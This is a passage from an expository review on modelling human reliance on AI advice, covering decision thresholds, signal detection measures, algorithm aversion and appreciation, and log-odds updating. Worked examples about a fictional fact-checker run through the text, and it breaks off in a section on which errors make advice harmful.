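# Modelling how people rely on AI advice: confidence, decision thresholds and the difficulty of estimating them

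## What it means to rely on AI advice

Reliance on AI advice is the effect that an AI system's recommendation has on what a person decides or does. It arises wherever software makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's finding, a judge sets bail with a risk score available, or someone asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true. Psychologists and computer scientists try to explain why people accept some of this advice and reject the rest. Most of their explanations depend on quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how sure the person was at first and how convinced they had to be before following the advice.

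### From evidence to choice

Suppose Ana, a fact-checker at a magazine, is checking the claim that a bridge opened before 1900. She looks at a photograph, recalls a little about the town, and judges the claim true, but she is only 60% sure. An AI system then answers "false", and Ana has to mark the claim true or false.

From the photograph and the memory, she forms a private judgement ("true") and an internal confidence, her sense of how likely that judgement is to be right, before she reports it to anyone. When she receives the AI's advice, she revises her belief by an amount that depends on how good she thinks the AI is. She then compares the revised belief with a decision threshold, the strength of evidence she requires before taking an action, which here is giving up her own answer for the AI's.

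Beliefs are easier to combine as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and 80% has ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If Ana thinks the AI is right about 80% of such claims, and that its mistakes are independent of hers, her log-odds for "true" should go from 0.41 to 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. That is a probability of about 27%, so she now gives the AI's answer, "false", 73%. With a threshold of 50%, she switches. If she wants to be 80% sure before changing her answer, she keeps "true", and a colleague watching her could not tell whether her threshold was high or she thought the AI was inaccurate.

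| Step | In Ana's case | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Photograph, memory | The photograph, though not what she made of it |
| Private judgement | "True" | Only if she has to answer before the advice appears |
| Internal confidence | 60% | At most a number she reports |
| Advice | "False" | Yes |
| Revised belief | 27% that the claim is true | At most a second reported number |
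| Decision threshold | 50%, or 80% | No |
| Choice | "False", or "true" | Yes |

Statisticians call the hidden entries latent variables, which are quantities in a model that they infer from data because they cannot observe them. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If Ana reports 60% confidence on each of a hundred claims and is right on sixty, her reports are well calibrated. If she is right on fifty, she is overconfident by ten points. Even perfectly calibrated reports would not reveal her threshold.

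### Counting reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it may not match trust. Ana may give the AI six out of seven on a trust questionnaire and never change an answer because of it, or she may distrust it and follow it anyway when a deadline is ten minutes away. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed the right advice. Twenty of them also collected ratings of feelings and impressions, and the reviewers concluded that such ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate.

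Behaviour is not simple to count either. Suppose Ana checks a hundred claims, answering each one first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer.

| First answers | Claims | Ana ends with the AI's answer | Ana ends with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Only Ana right | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Agreement means that the final answer matches the AI's, whether or not the advice caused it, and Ana's agreement is 82%. Switching means giving up her own answer for the AI's after the two disagreed, which she did in 12 of 30 disagreements, or 40%. Her agreement rate overstates how often she follows the AI, since its advice changed only 12 of her answers. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability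 that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from her own, so reliance is undefined when the two answers match.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Whether Ana over-relies or under-relies depends on which claims are counted. Across all claims, she ended up with the AI's answer on 13 of the 22 it got wrong (59%) and rejected only 9 of the 78 it got right (12%), so by that count she over-relies. But she had made the same mistake unaided on ten of those 13 claims. Among the claims where her first answer differed from the AI's, she accepted 3 of 12 wrong answers (25%) and rejected 9 of 18 right ones (50%), which looks like under-reliance. Both methods are in current use. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that compare final answers with the advice, regardless of the first answer, and another ten that count only disagreements.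 The second method yields four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists: a person with a right first answer keeps it or gives it up, and a person with a wrong one corrects it or keeps it.

Guo and colleagues describe the same confusion in published experiments. Teams of a human and an AI often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet the researchers who ran those experiments traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. The proposed solution is to separate two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong cases. The second is a failure of discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. This ability is written d′ in signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Ana has some of it, since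 she accepted half of the right advice and a quarter of the wrong. Her final score is 78 out of 100, against 72 alone, but the AI also scores 78, so she could have had the same result by accepting all its advice. With perfect discrimination she would have scored 90.

### Two procedures

Those counts depend on Ana having answered before seeing the advice. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of running such an experiment. In the sequential procedure, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and may then revise. In the concurrent procedure, the person sees the advice together with the problem and answers once.

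The sequential procedure lets researchers see when people switch their answers. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used it and four used the concurrent procedure, with some using both. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the sequential procedure. Participants answered thirty two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

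On the 70 claims where Ana and the AI agreed at the start, the advice may still have raised her confidence or stopped her from looking further, and her answers would show neither. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer, so that the second stays closer to it than it otherwise would. In many workplaces, nobody records an unaided answer, because showing the recommendation at once saves time.

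The concurrent procedure is closer to such workplaces, but it records only one answer per problem. An observer would see that 82 of Ana's answers matched the AI's, but couldn't tell that she would have given 70 of them anyway and that the advice produced the other 12. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to infer this split from how people perform without help.

### Aversion and appreciation

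Engineers first met these questions before modern AI, with autopilots and plant controllers. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley also cautioned that the use of automation is hard to predict, because individuals differ greatly and because trust, workload and risk interact.

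The sequential method comes from psychological research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The same research supplied a measure for numerical answers called weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of 20 pounds, a weight of 0.30. On average, people move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.50) would generally be more accurate.

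*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the field one of its two best-known labels. It reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their programme. In the first study, some participants watched fifteen forecasts by a statistical model, some made fifteen of their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice the model's error on a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results, and so its mistakes, chose it less often. Even among participants who had watched the model beat the human, the drop was clear in three of the four studies with a comparison group.

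Confidence accounts for part of this. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's, while seeing human errors barely changed confidence in the human. But most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. In Ana's chain, this looks like a threshold above the halfway mark, though a five-point rating may also miss some of what people thought of a model they had seen err.

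Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what seems to be the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, and varied only its stated source. Participants weighted the advice at 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and at 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. The same preference appeared for song rankings and romantic attraction, although the 119 researchers polled by the team had expected the opposite for attraction.

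The two results are compatible because participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm err, and the people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err also favoured it or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without any record of past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but 66% chose it over their own. In a further experiment, seventy national security professionals discounted advice from every source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

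"Appreciation" also does not mean that people rely on an algorithm enough. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses and that the human advice came from one person. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person a weight of 0.24. By the researchers' own standard, the right weights were 1 and 0.5, so participants favoured the algorithm but also under-relied on it more than on the person. An average level of reliance is therefore close to uninformative by itself, because the same average can come from people who have seen the system fail or people who have not, and from sound or unsound choices about which advice to take.

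### What a human check is worth

Institutions count on people to catch an AI's mistakes. Researchers and policymakers have often recommended giving a human the power to override the AI in lending, hiring and health care, as a "last line of defense". Whether this works depends on human reliability, which is how dependably a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice in a given setting.

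How often a person follows an AI's advice does not determine how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no cases and a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations. All ten final decisions are right if she overrides the AI's three mistakes, but only four are right if she overrides three correct recommendations. Someone who follows 70% of the advice but can't tell good recommendations from bad would be right 58% of the time on average, which is worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, people can override fewer of its recommendations before accuracy has to fall. If the AI is right 90% of the time, overriding more than a fifth of its recommendations lowers accuracy, whichever ones are overridden.

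So to judge what Ana's check adds, an editor needs to know which claims it works on and under what conditions. Jones and colleagues found that people came to follow an accurate chatbot more than an inaccurate one only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer every time still persuaded people in 48% of cases.

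## When a person accepts advice: evidence, discrimination and threshold

When Ana and the AI disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is right. Whether she should switch to the AI's answer depends on how likely the AI is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be for her.

### The acceptance rule

Let q be the probability that the AI is right, given everything Ana knows about the claim and about the AI. If she switches, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a wrong switch costs her W. If she keeps her answer, she is wrong with probability q, and a missed correction costs her M. Switching has the lower expected cost when (1 − q)W < qM, or

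q / (1 − q) > W / M.

So she should accept the advice when the odds that the AI is right exceed W / M, which is how bad a wrong switch is relative to wrongly keeping her own answer. As a probability, this threshold is W / (W + M), which is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and 80% when a wrong switch is four times as bad.

On the bridge claim, the odds in the AI's favour were 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. Ana should therefore switch unless a wrong switch would be more than 2.7 times as bad for her as a missed correction. The rule gives no extra weight to her answer just because it is hers, but the threshold can depend on the direction of the disagreement. A dermatologist who wrongly switches to an AI's view that a mole is harmless leaves a cancer in place, while one who wrongly switches to its view that a mole is suspicious performs an unnecessary biopsy.

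### Hit rates, false alarms and the criterion

Ana may not be able to put a number on q, but signal detection theory can describe her decision without one. Each disagreement leaves her with some impression of how plausible the AI's answer is, and she accepts the answer when that impression exceeds a criterion, c, which is the theory's version of the decision threshold. In the standard model, these impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +d′/2 when the AI is right and on −d′/2 when it is wrong, so d′ is the distance between the two centres.

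A sequential experiment supplies two proportions, and these determine both quantities. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that she accepts when she and the AI disagree, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect advice that she accepts. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1, then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)].

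Ana accepted 9 of 18 correct answers and 3 of 12 incorrect ones, so her d′ is 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67 and her c is 0.34. A person with a positive c leans towards rejecting advice whatever its quality, and one with a negative c leans towards accepting it. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and then act on the difference.

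The acceptance rule gives the best place for the criterion. In this model, an impression of strength x multiplies the odds that the AI is right by e^(d′x), so the best criterion is

c* = [ln(W/M) − ln(prior odds)] / d′,

where the prior odds are the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement before anyone looks at the particular case. For Ana these are 18 to 12. With equal costs her best criterion is −0.41/0.67 ≈ −0.60, well below her actual 0.34, and moving it there would raise her expected score from 78 to about 80. The formula also covers people with almost no discrimination. As d′ approaches zero, c* falls without limit if the AI is usually right, so someone who can't tell good advice from bad should simply accept all of it.

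### Ten data sets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this model on ten data sets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions and endoscopists had judged growths in the colon. Other participants had looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, classified reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether an offender would be rearrested. The researchers write assisted accuracy as

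p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI HR,

where p_H is the person's accuracy alone and p_AI is the AI's. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where the person correctly resists the AI, and the third those where the AI corrects the person. Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that people and the AI make their mistakes independently. When a researcher can count the disagreements directly, this assumption is unnecessary: assisted accuracy is unaided accuracy, plus HR times the share of cases where only the AI is right, minus FAR times the share where only the person is right. For Ana that is 72 + 0.50 × 18 − 0.25 × 12 = 78.

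Across the ten data sets, the AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with people in about a third of cases. When it disagreed and was right (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong (13% of all cases), they rejected its answer 80% of the time. That 80% is weak evidence of good judgement on its own, because people also rejected 66% of the correct advice, and someone who never listened to the AI would have rejected all of the wrong advice.

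Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which people don't have to decide whether to accept advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by recombining answers that people had already given without help. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It required a second person in 20 to 49% of cases. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants, the procedure did slightly worse than AI advice.

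### What the pooled rates imply

The pooled figures allow a rough calculation of what people lost and why. It is only an illustration, since it treats everybody in ten different tasks as a single decision-maker with equal costs for both mistakes. The hit rate is 0.34 and the false alarm rate 0.20, which gives

d′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.43 and c = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) ≈ 0.63.

The prior odds that the AI is right when it disagrees with the person are 21 to 13, so the best criterion is −ln(21/13)/0.43 ≈ −1.1. The table shows how much different ways of settling disagreements would add to unaided accuracy.

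| In a disagreement | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Net gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| What people did | 34% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Always switch to the AI's answer | 100% | 100% | 8.0 |
| Best criterion with d′ of 0.43 | 91% | 82% | 8.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 53% | 8.0 |
| Perfect discrimination | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

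People captured a little over half of what they would have gained by always deferring to the AI. Their ability to tell good advice from bad was so slight that using it perfectly would have added only half a point over always accepting the advice. Better discrimination would help more. If d′ rose to 1 and people stayed as reluctant to accept advice, they would gain nearly 8 points, or about 11 if they also used the best criterion.

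The tie-breaking row is the most surprising. The second person's choices correspond to a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. So tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at separating the AI's correct answers from its mistakes, and they did better mainly because they sided with the AI much more often. Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice for the weak results of advised people. On the pooled rates, the second accounts for nearly all of the tie-breaker's advantage. (These rates give an advantage of 3.5 points, not 4.45, because averages over different data sets do not multiply exactly.)

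The tie-breaker also does not beat the AI alone on these figures. One reason is that people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. The pooled shares imply an unaided accuracy of about 69%, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. The argument for tie-breaking is strongest where law or ethics requires a human to approve the outcome.

Berger and colleagues also looked at four data sets in which some participants saw an explanation of the AI's answer. They found no clear pattern in d′ or c, although explanations might be expected to raise d′. In 37 of 41 comparisons, their model correctly predicted whether advice or tie-breaking would be more accurate. This is a weaker test than it sounds because the model takes its hit and false alarm rates from the same choices whose accuracy it predicts.

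### Alarms and their operators

Engineers had worked out much of this for alarms decades earlier. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied people monitoring factories, cockpits and power plants with an automatic alarm. They modelled the operator and the alarm as two detectors receiving noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold so that the alarm does best by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not best for the alarm and the operator together, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator divides her attention.

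In this work the "signal" is a fault in the world, whereas for Berger and colleagues it is the correctness of the advice, but the reasoning is the same. An operator reads an instrument and declares a fault if the reading exceeds a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of mistake is. An alarm changes the odds of a fault, so the operator needs two cutoffs, a lower one when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent. The distance between them shows how much weight she gives the alarm.

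Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured this distance. Sixty students played factory inspectors and decided whether rectangles of varying length were intact or defective. Defective ones were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped, and a red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict. Changing the overlap controlled how well students could do alone. In the condition where the light had the largest advantage, students with a d′ of 1 worked with a light whose d′ was 2.3. That light caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items, so a red light should multiply the odds of a defect by 0.87/0.13, or almost seven, and a green light should divide them by the same factor. The students' two cutoffs, one for each light colour, should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart. They were 2.0 apart,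 and the students' d′ with the light's help was 2.0, lower than the light's alone. The students had practised on fifty items with feedback after each one, so inexperience does not obviously explain the result.

People move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the threshold. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), Meyer and Kuchar list examples from industrial inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, and conclude that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. The evidence that people give too much weight to worthless aids is mixed. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Joachim Meyer found that students kept responding to a warning light that carried no information, even after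 plenty of practice. But in a more demanding task, reported in Maltz and Meyer's *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants tended to ignore poor cues and rely only on very good ones.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most that a perfectly rational operator could gain. If the operator and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combination has a d′ of about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is 2 and the operator's is still 1, the combination reaches only 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing even when she weighs the evidence perfectly. The gain is small partly because the alarm gives only a yes or no. Even these calculated gains are optimistic, because they assume that the operator and the alarm receive independent information. In practice, a small error in how much the operator trusts a much better alarm easily cancels her contribution.

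In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is holding back when it is silent. An operator tired of false alarms may ignore the alarm and still take its silence as proof that all is well. The distinction applies to any advice with two possible answers, and a single c for "accepting advice" averages over the two responses. For the dermatologist, it would combine her responses to "harmless" and "cancer", although the acceptance rule gives her good reason to treat them differently.

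### Too much, too little, or on the wrong cases

The criterion and d′ describe a person's behaviour without saying how well anyone could have done on the same cases. Guo and colleagues supply that comparison with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows how often each adviser is right on cases like it. They define four scores:

- the baseline, from always following whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate overall;
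- the benchmark, from choosing between them as well as possible on every case;
- the constrained benchmark, from switching exactly as often as the real person did, but on the best-chosen cases;
- the real person's score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark to make them comparable across experiments.

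Ana's baseline is 78, the AI's own score. If a careful enough reader could tell from each claim who was right, the benchmark is 90. Ana switched 12 times, and 12 perfectly chosen switches would have raised her score from 72 to 84. Her actual score was 78, so she lost 6 points by switching too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong cases.

That split depends heavily on how much information the claims contain. If nobody could get more from them than Ana did, with her d′ of 0.67, the benchmark would fall to about 80, a rational person who switched 12 times would also score 78, and the whole loss would come from switching too seldom. Guo and colleagues face this problem with real data, because every hotel review or legal puzzle is different and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on exact copies of it. For their main estimates, they treat the recorded outcomes as if a rational person could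 have known them, which sets the benchmark too high. They also grouped similar cases to get an estimate that tends to be too low, and report that their conclusions held.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from a law school admission test and concluded that explanations made them over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people switched to the AI's answer too often, but found that this did very little to lower their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so telling participants to be more sceptical would hardly have helped.

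In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the benchmark was barely above the AI's own score. Such an experiment is unlikely to show that people and AI do better together, however sensibly the participants behave. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted rearrests, and some had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Answering first brought the amount of switching closer to the ideal, which lowered the reliance loss, but these participants were slightly worse at picking the right cases, so their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

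Guo and colleagues admit that the two losses are hard to treat separately in practice, since a change that reduces one will probably affect the other. Their method also does not distinguish between two possible causes of discrimination loss. A person may misjudge whether the AI is right or whether she is right herself.

### Agreement and accuracy when there is no first answer

Researchers cannot observe disagreements under the concurrent procedure, so they cannot calculate a hit rate. Schoeffer and colleagues instead use the AI's accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions, and the level of agreement, which they call adherence.

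If a person can't tell correct advice from incorrect, she follows the same fraction A of each. She is right when she follows correct advice and when she overrides incorrect advice, so with an AI of accuracy p her expected accuracy is

pA + (1 − p)(1 − A) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A.

When the AI is right more than half the time, this rises steadily with A. An explanation that only makes people agree more often will therefore raise accuracy without helping them recognise when the AI is wrong. To separate the two effects, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest accuracy possible at a given level of agreement, and score the quality of reliance, Q, from 0 at the bottom of that range to 1 at the top. Ana agreed with the AI on 82 claims and overrode it on 18. She would have scored 96 if all 18 overrides had been correct and 60 if all had been wrong. She scored 78, which is halfway between,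 so her Q is 0.5.

The method was applied to an experiment by Liu and colleagues with an AI that was right 67.4% of the time. Participants followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases. They overrode correct advice more than twice as often as incorrect advice (10.0% of cases against 4.1%), and their Q was 0.29. By the formula above, overriding at random would have made them right in about 62.5% of cases, so their choices about when to override were no better than chance.

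Q counts a person's own knowledge as good reliance, because many of their answers would match the AI's even without advice. If Ana had ignored the AI completely, her answers would still have matched it on 70 claims and she would have scored 72. The possible scores at that level of agreement range from 48 to 92, so her Q would have been 0.55, higher than her Q when she used the advice and scored 78. Q is better suited to comparing groups who do the same task with the same AI than to judging whether advice helped.

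Small experiments can also make people look better at judging advice than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows a random seven of ten recommendations from an AI with 70% accuracy has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

### Testing the assumptions

The model behind d′ and c assumes that a person's impressions vary equally when the AI is right and when it is wrong. One hit rate and one false alarm rate aren't enough to test this, because a model with two free quantities will always fit two numbers exactly. Suppose impressions of correct advice are 1.5 times as variable as impressions of incorrect advice. That model fits the pooled rates from Berger and colleagues just as well, but under it a person whose criterion leads them to accept 82% of incorrect advice would accept only 77% of correct advice. The net gain would then be 5.6 points, less than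 from always switching. The 8.5 points in the table therefore depend on the equal-variance assumption, unlike the 8 points from always switching.

To check it, researchers need several pairs of rates from the same people, for example by changing the payoffs so that they become more or less willing to accept advice. The pairs trace out a curve whose shape depends on the two spreads. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment that gives some reason for doubt. It suggests that operators have a different curve when an alarm sounds than when it is silent, perhaps because the alarm makes them look more carefully.

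Berger and colleagues also assume, as Guo and colleagues do, that nobody abandons an answer on which the AI agrees. That seems safe when people revise an answer seconds after giving it, but less safe in the colonoscopy data, where endoscopists diagnosed the same video clips again at least two weeks later. Doctors do not always give the same diagnosis twice. A second diagnosis that happens to move towards the AI's counts as accepted advice, but one that moves away from an answer matching the AI's is left out of both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Ordinary inconsistency would therefore raise both rates.

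In four of the ten data sets, different people answered with and without the AI, so the researchers had to estimate how many people had changed their minds. They divided the shift between the two groups by the share of the unaided group that disagreed with the AI. When everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI, they recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although there was nobody to persuade. This makes people look less willing to accept advice than they were. In the headline data, the language model was "unsure" about 65% of the true headlines. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, so a participant who ignored an "unsure" response could count as having rejected bad advice.

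More generally, pooling data from different people can understate how well each of them discriminates. If two people both have a d′ of 1, but one is very reluctant to accept advice (c = 1) and the other very willing (c = −1), their hit rates are 31% and 93%, and their false alarm rates are 7% and 69%. The averages are 62% and 38%, which correspond to a d′ of 0.62 and a c of 0. These averages imply worse discrimination than either person has and a criterion that neither uses. This kind of averaging could explain some of the poor discrimination in the pooled data. Even for one person, the same c could reflect a low opinion of the AI or a demanding standard of proof.

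Averaging over tasks hides differences in what people ought to do. On the hotel reviews, participants working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and they could have matched the tie-breaking procedure just by taking more advice. On the book reviews, participants working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so always switching to the AI's answer would have lowered their accuracy by four percentage points.

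## How people combine an AI's judgement with their own

A hit rate records only whether a person ended up with the AI's answer, but people often move part of the way towards it. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia may raise that estimate to 35% after seeing an AI's result and still make the same decision. Explaining such shifts requires a model of how people combine two judgements and a standard for how far they should have moved.

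### Weight on advice

Weight on advice, which Logg and colleagues used for numerical estimates, does capture partial moves:

weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The ratio is negative if a person moves away from the advice, and it becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 160 pounds, is advised 163 and then says 166 has a weight of 2, though she may just have had second thoughts. If her first guess had been 163, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

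Researchers usually cap the weight at 1, but this can hide sensible behaviour when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose Ana is 70% sure that a claim is true, and an AI with independent evidence puts it at 80%. If true and false claims are equally common, she should add the AI's log-odds (1.39) to her own (0.85), which gives about 2.2, or a probability of 90%. She has then moved 20 points in response to an estimate 10 points from her own, so the weight is 2. A cap of 1 would record this as copying the AI. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set their cap at 5 to allow for people who become more confident than the advice.

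The correct weight also depends on where a person starts. If the AI puts the claim at 20%, Ana should end at 27% after a first answer of 60%, and at 69% after a first answer of 90%. The weights are 0.82 and 0.30, although she treats the AI's evidence as equally strong both times. So a low weight among confident people doesn't show that they are stubborn. Averages are also ambiguous, because an average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way to the AI's answer, or that three in ten people adopted it and the others ignored it.

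### Whether to move, and how far

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people often do not change their answers at all after seeing advice. In their main experiments, 436 people each answered 32 two-option questions of one kind: which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider, saw advice and answered again. The advice was the average of the answers given by about 50 earlier participants, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others that it came from humans.

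Participants moved the slider by at least the width of its knob (3.5% of the scale) on only 34 to 55% of questions, depending on the task and the stated source of the advice. They moved it about six percentage points more often for advice from the "AI" on paintings, cities and incomes, and about six points more often for advice from the "humans" on sarcasm. This matched their opinions about whether an AI or an average person would do better at each task. Among participants who moved the slider, the stated source made no detectable difference to how far they moved it.

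The researchers therefore proposed the activation-integration model. In the activation stage, people either respond to the advice or ignore it. In the integration stage, those who respond decide how much to change their own judgement. The researchers estimated that people were more likely to respond when they thought the source was good at the task, and less likely when they were already confident. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of responding by 44%. People's opinion of the source had no detectable effect on how much they changed their judgement.

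In a smaller experiment, 37 dermatologists judged whether to biopsy skin lesions. They responded to about 30% of the advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Those with more years of practice responded less often, but there was no clear difference in how far they shifted their judgements.

The evidence suggests two separate stages, but people may leave the slider still without ignoring the advice. Participants who were almost certain had no room to move further when the advice agreed with them, and someone who correctly gave weak advice little weight might move the slider by less than the width of its knob. The effect of people's opinion of the source was also not robust. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with advice described as 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, the estimated effect was close to zero in the 65% group and negative in the 95%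 group.

### The log-odds model

The activation-integration model describes what people do, but it has no standard for how far they should have moved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, supply one by adapting a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

final log-odds = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (own log-odds).

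A person's own log-odds represent her belief without the AI. The AI's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's output is if a disease is present than if it is absent. An ideal updater gives both terms a weight of one (b = d = 1), provided the evidence term contains only what the AI adds to what she already knows.

The probability an AI displays combines its evidence with the base rate. For example, a calibrated AI might give a patient a 30% chance of a disease that 15% of patients have. The log-odds have risen from −1.73 to −0.85, so the AI's evidence is about +0.9, which favours the disease even though 30% looks mildly reassuring.

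Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely (log-odds of −1.39) and an AI supplies independent evidence of +2. An ideal updater reaches −1.39 + 2 = 0.61, or 65%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists have a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which gives

0.26 × 2 + 0.88 × (−1.39) ≈ −0.70,

or 33%. The radiologist moves in the right direction, but by 13 percentage points instead of 45.

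Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own (b < d), as this radiologist does. Automation bias is the opposite (b > d). Someone with b = d = 0.5 is too cautious but shows neither error, because she discounts both sources equally. A separate error is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when both come partly from the same observations, such as the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

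### Which errors can make advice harmful

An ideal updater can't expect to do worse with an AI's evidence than without it, since she could always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which errors can make people do worse, on average, with the evidence.

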